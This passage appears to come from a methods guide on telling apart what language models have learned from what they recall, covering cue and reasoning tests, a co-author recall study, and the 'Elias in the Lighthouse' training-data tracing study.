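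Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 had learned 95–98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it, so most of their failures came from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

Reasoning helps to separate the explanations. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered about 40–65% of the facts they had learned but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–15% of those they apparently hadn't learned. If missing answers return when reasoning is turned on, that is some evidence that the model had learned them.

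The study also compared the most and least popular fifths of the facts. The models had learned almost as many of the obscure facts as the popular ones, but recalled them much less often. In a many-question task, a model may therefore give its usual guess for obscure politicians even if their birthplaces are stored in its weights.

#### Checking that the cue doesn't give the answer away

For a closed set, a helpful passage can make the answer easy to guess. A biography that mentions a career in Columbus and a degree from Ohio State University points to Ohio even if the model has never encountered the person. This could make the 95–98% figure somewhat too high, although the researchers designed the passages not to reveal the answers.

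The tester can check by replacing the person's name with an invented one. If the model still answers "Ohio", the passage gave the answer away. Multiple-choice cues need a similar check, because a model guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and some models can choose a wrong option because it is well known.

With those checks in place, a tester might take 100 politicians for whom the model wrongly answered "New York" and ask about each one again with a cue. If 80 answers are now correct, recall was probably the main problem. If the model is still at chance level, it probably never learned those birthplaces. But the tester should try more than one cue before concluding this, since a poor cue can fail to bring back a birthplace the model has learned.

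#### Who gets remembered

Kalhor and Mashhadi tested how well three models recall the co-authors of 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions, half highly cited and half much less so. They gave each model the researcher's name and field and asked for co-authors, without web search. All three models named a significantly larger share of the real co-authors for highly cited researchers. Kalhor and Mashhadi attribute this to reference lists, which repeat the names on a highly cited paper every time another paper cites it.

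This is memorisation in the looser sense, but several parts of the method make its size uncertain:

- The study dropped replies in which a model gave no answer or produced a list that the records didn't support. If less-cited researchers received more of these replies, the true gap is larger than the reported one.
- Two surnames counted as the same if they were similar enough. By the usual formula, "Wang" and "Yang" would match, which adds false successes.
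- The two sources of real co-authors barely agreed. Google Scholar listed about 15 per researcher on average, and the bibliographic database OpenAlex listed about 172.

The gap went in the same direction with both sources, so the choice of source doesn't explain it. There were exceptions, such as clinical medicine, where the models did about equally well for both groups.

The study can't show whether the models had failed to learn the missing co-authors or only failed to recall them, because every prompt asked for names without a cue. A follow-up could offer four names and ask which person had written papers with the researcher. If the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, failed recall would be the more likely cause.

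### Trace the answer to training text

Some developers publish their training data, so a tester can look there for the source of a repeated answer. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, did this for a character who keeps appearing in stories by language models. They gave each of four models five simple prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times per prompt. More than half of the 20,000 stories mentioned a lighthouse, 26.5% contained the name Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker".

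One of the four models was from the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public. The researchers compared the stories with that data and with 2,700 contemporary novels. The table shows how often three of the words appeared per million words of text.

| Text | Elias | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
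| OLMo 3 pretraining data, fiction | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| OLMo 3 post-training data, fiction | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels, so the models weren't simply reproducing the frequencies of published fiction. The name was much more common in the post-training stories than in the other sources, but the models still used it 46 times as often as those stories did. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (just under 4%) contained any of the 11 words.

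That share was 3% in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, 8% in the preferred replies for preference tuning and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. The increase fits the idea that the later training stages amplified a small set of stories, but doesn't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and towards safer material. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

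The counts also don't rule out the simpler explanation that the model is imitating its post-training stories. Many of those stories are fan fiction, whose characters came from the request, so we wouldn't expect Elias to appear in them. The more relevant figure is how often he appears when the request is just "Write a story". If there are few such examples and many of them feature Elias, imitation could produce much of the repetition. The carrot and potato counts had the same problem.

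To test for strict memorisation, a tester would search the training data for long passages from the generated stories rather than count single words. To show that particular documents caused the habit, a developer would have to retrain the model without them and see whether Elias disappeared. Outsiders can do neither for the three closed models, and OLMo's data is only a stand-in for theirs.

### Reading the results together

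No single test identifies the cause, because each result has more than one possible explanation. The table lists the explanation that each result favours and the main alternatives to rule out.

| Result | Explanation it favours | Rivals it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The description matches the base rates, but the separate answers don't | The model has the right shares but doesn't draw from them | It read the prompt as a request for its best guess |
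| The description and the separate answers miss the base rates in the same direction | The model's picture is skewed | The reference is wrong, or the model describes numbers poorly |
| The separate answers match once the prompt states the right shares | The model's own shares were wrong | The original prompt didn't make clear that it wanted a random draw |
| Another item takes over when the prompt forbids the favourite | The model strongly prefers a few items throughout the set | It is giving its next-best guess |
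| The answers match the remaining base rates when the prompt forbids the favourite | The problem is specific to that item | The extra instruction encouraged variety |
| Missing answers return with a cue or with reasoning | The model learned them but didn't recall them | The cue gave them away, or the model guessed |
| Missing answers don't return with several good cues | The model never learned them | The cues still weren't strong enough, or the model declined to guess |
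| The answers follow counts in text better than the base rates | The model recalls frequently mentioned items more readily | The counts include other meanings, or raters also preferred familiar items |
| A long passage matches the training text word for word | The model memorised it in the strict sense | The passage was in the prompt, or the model found it with a search tool |
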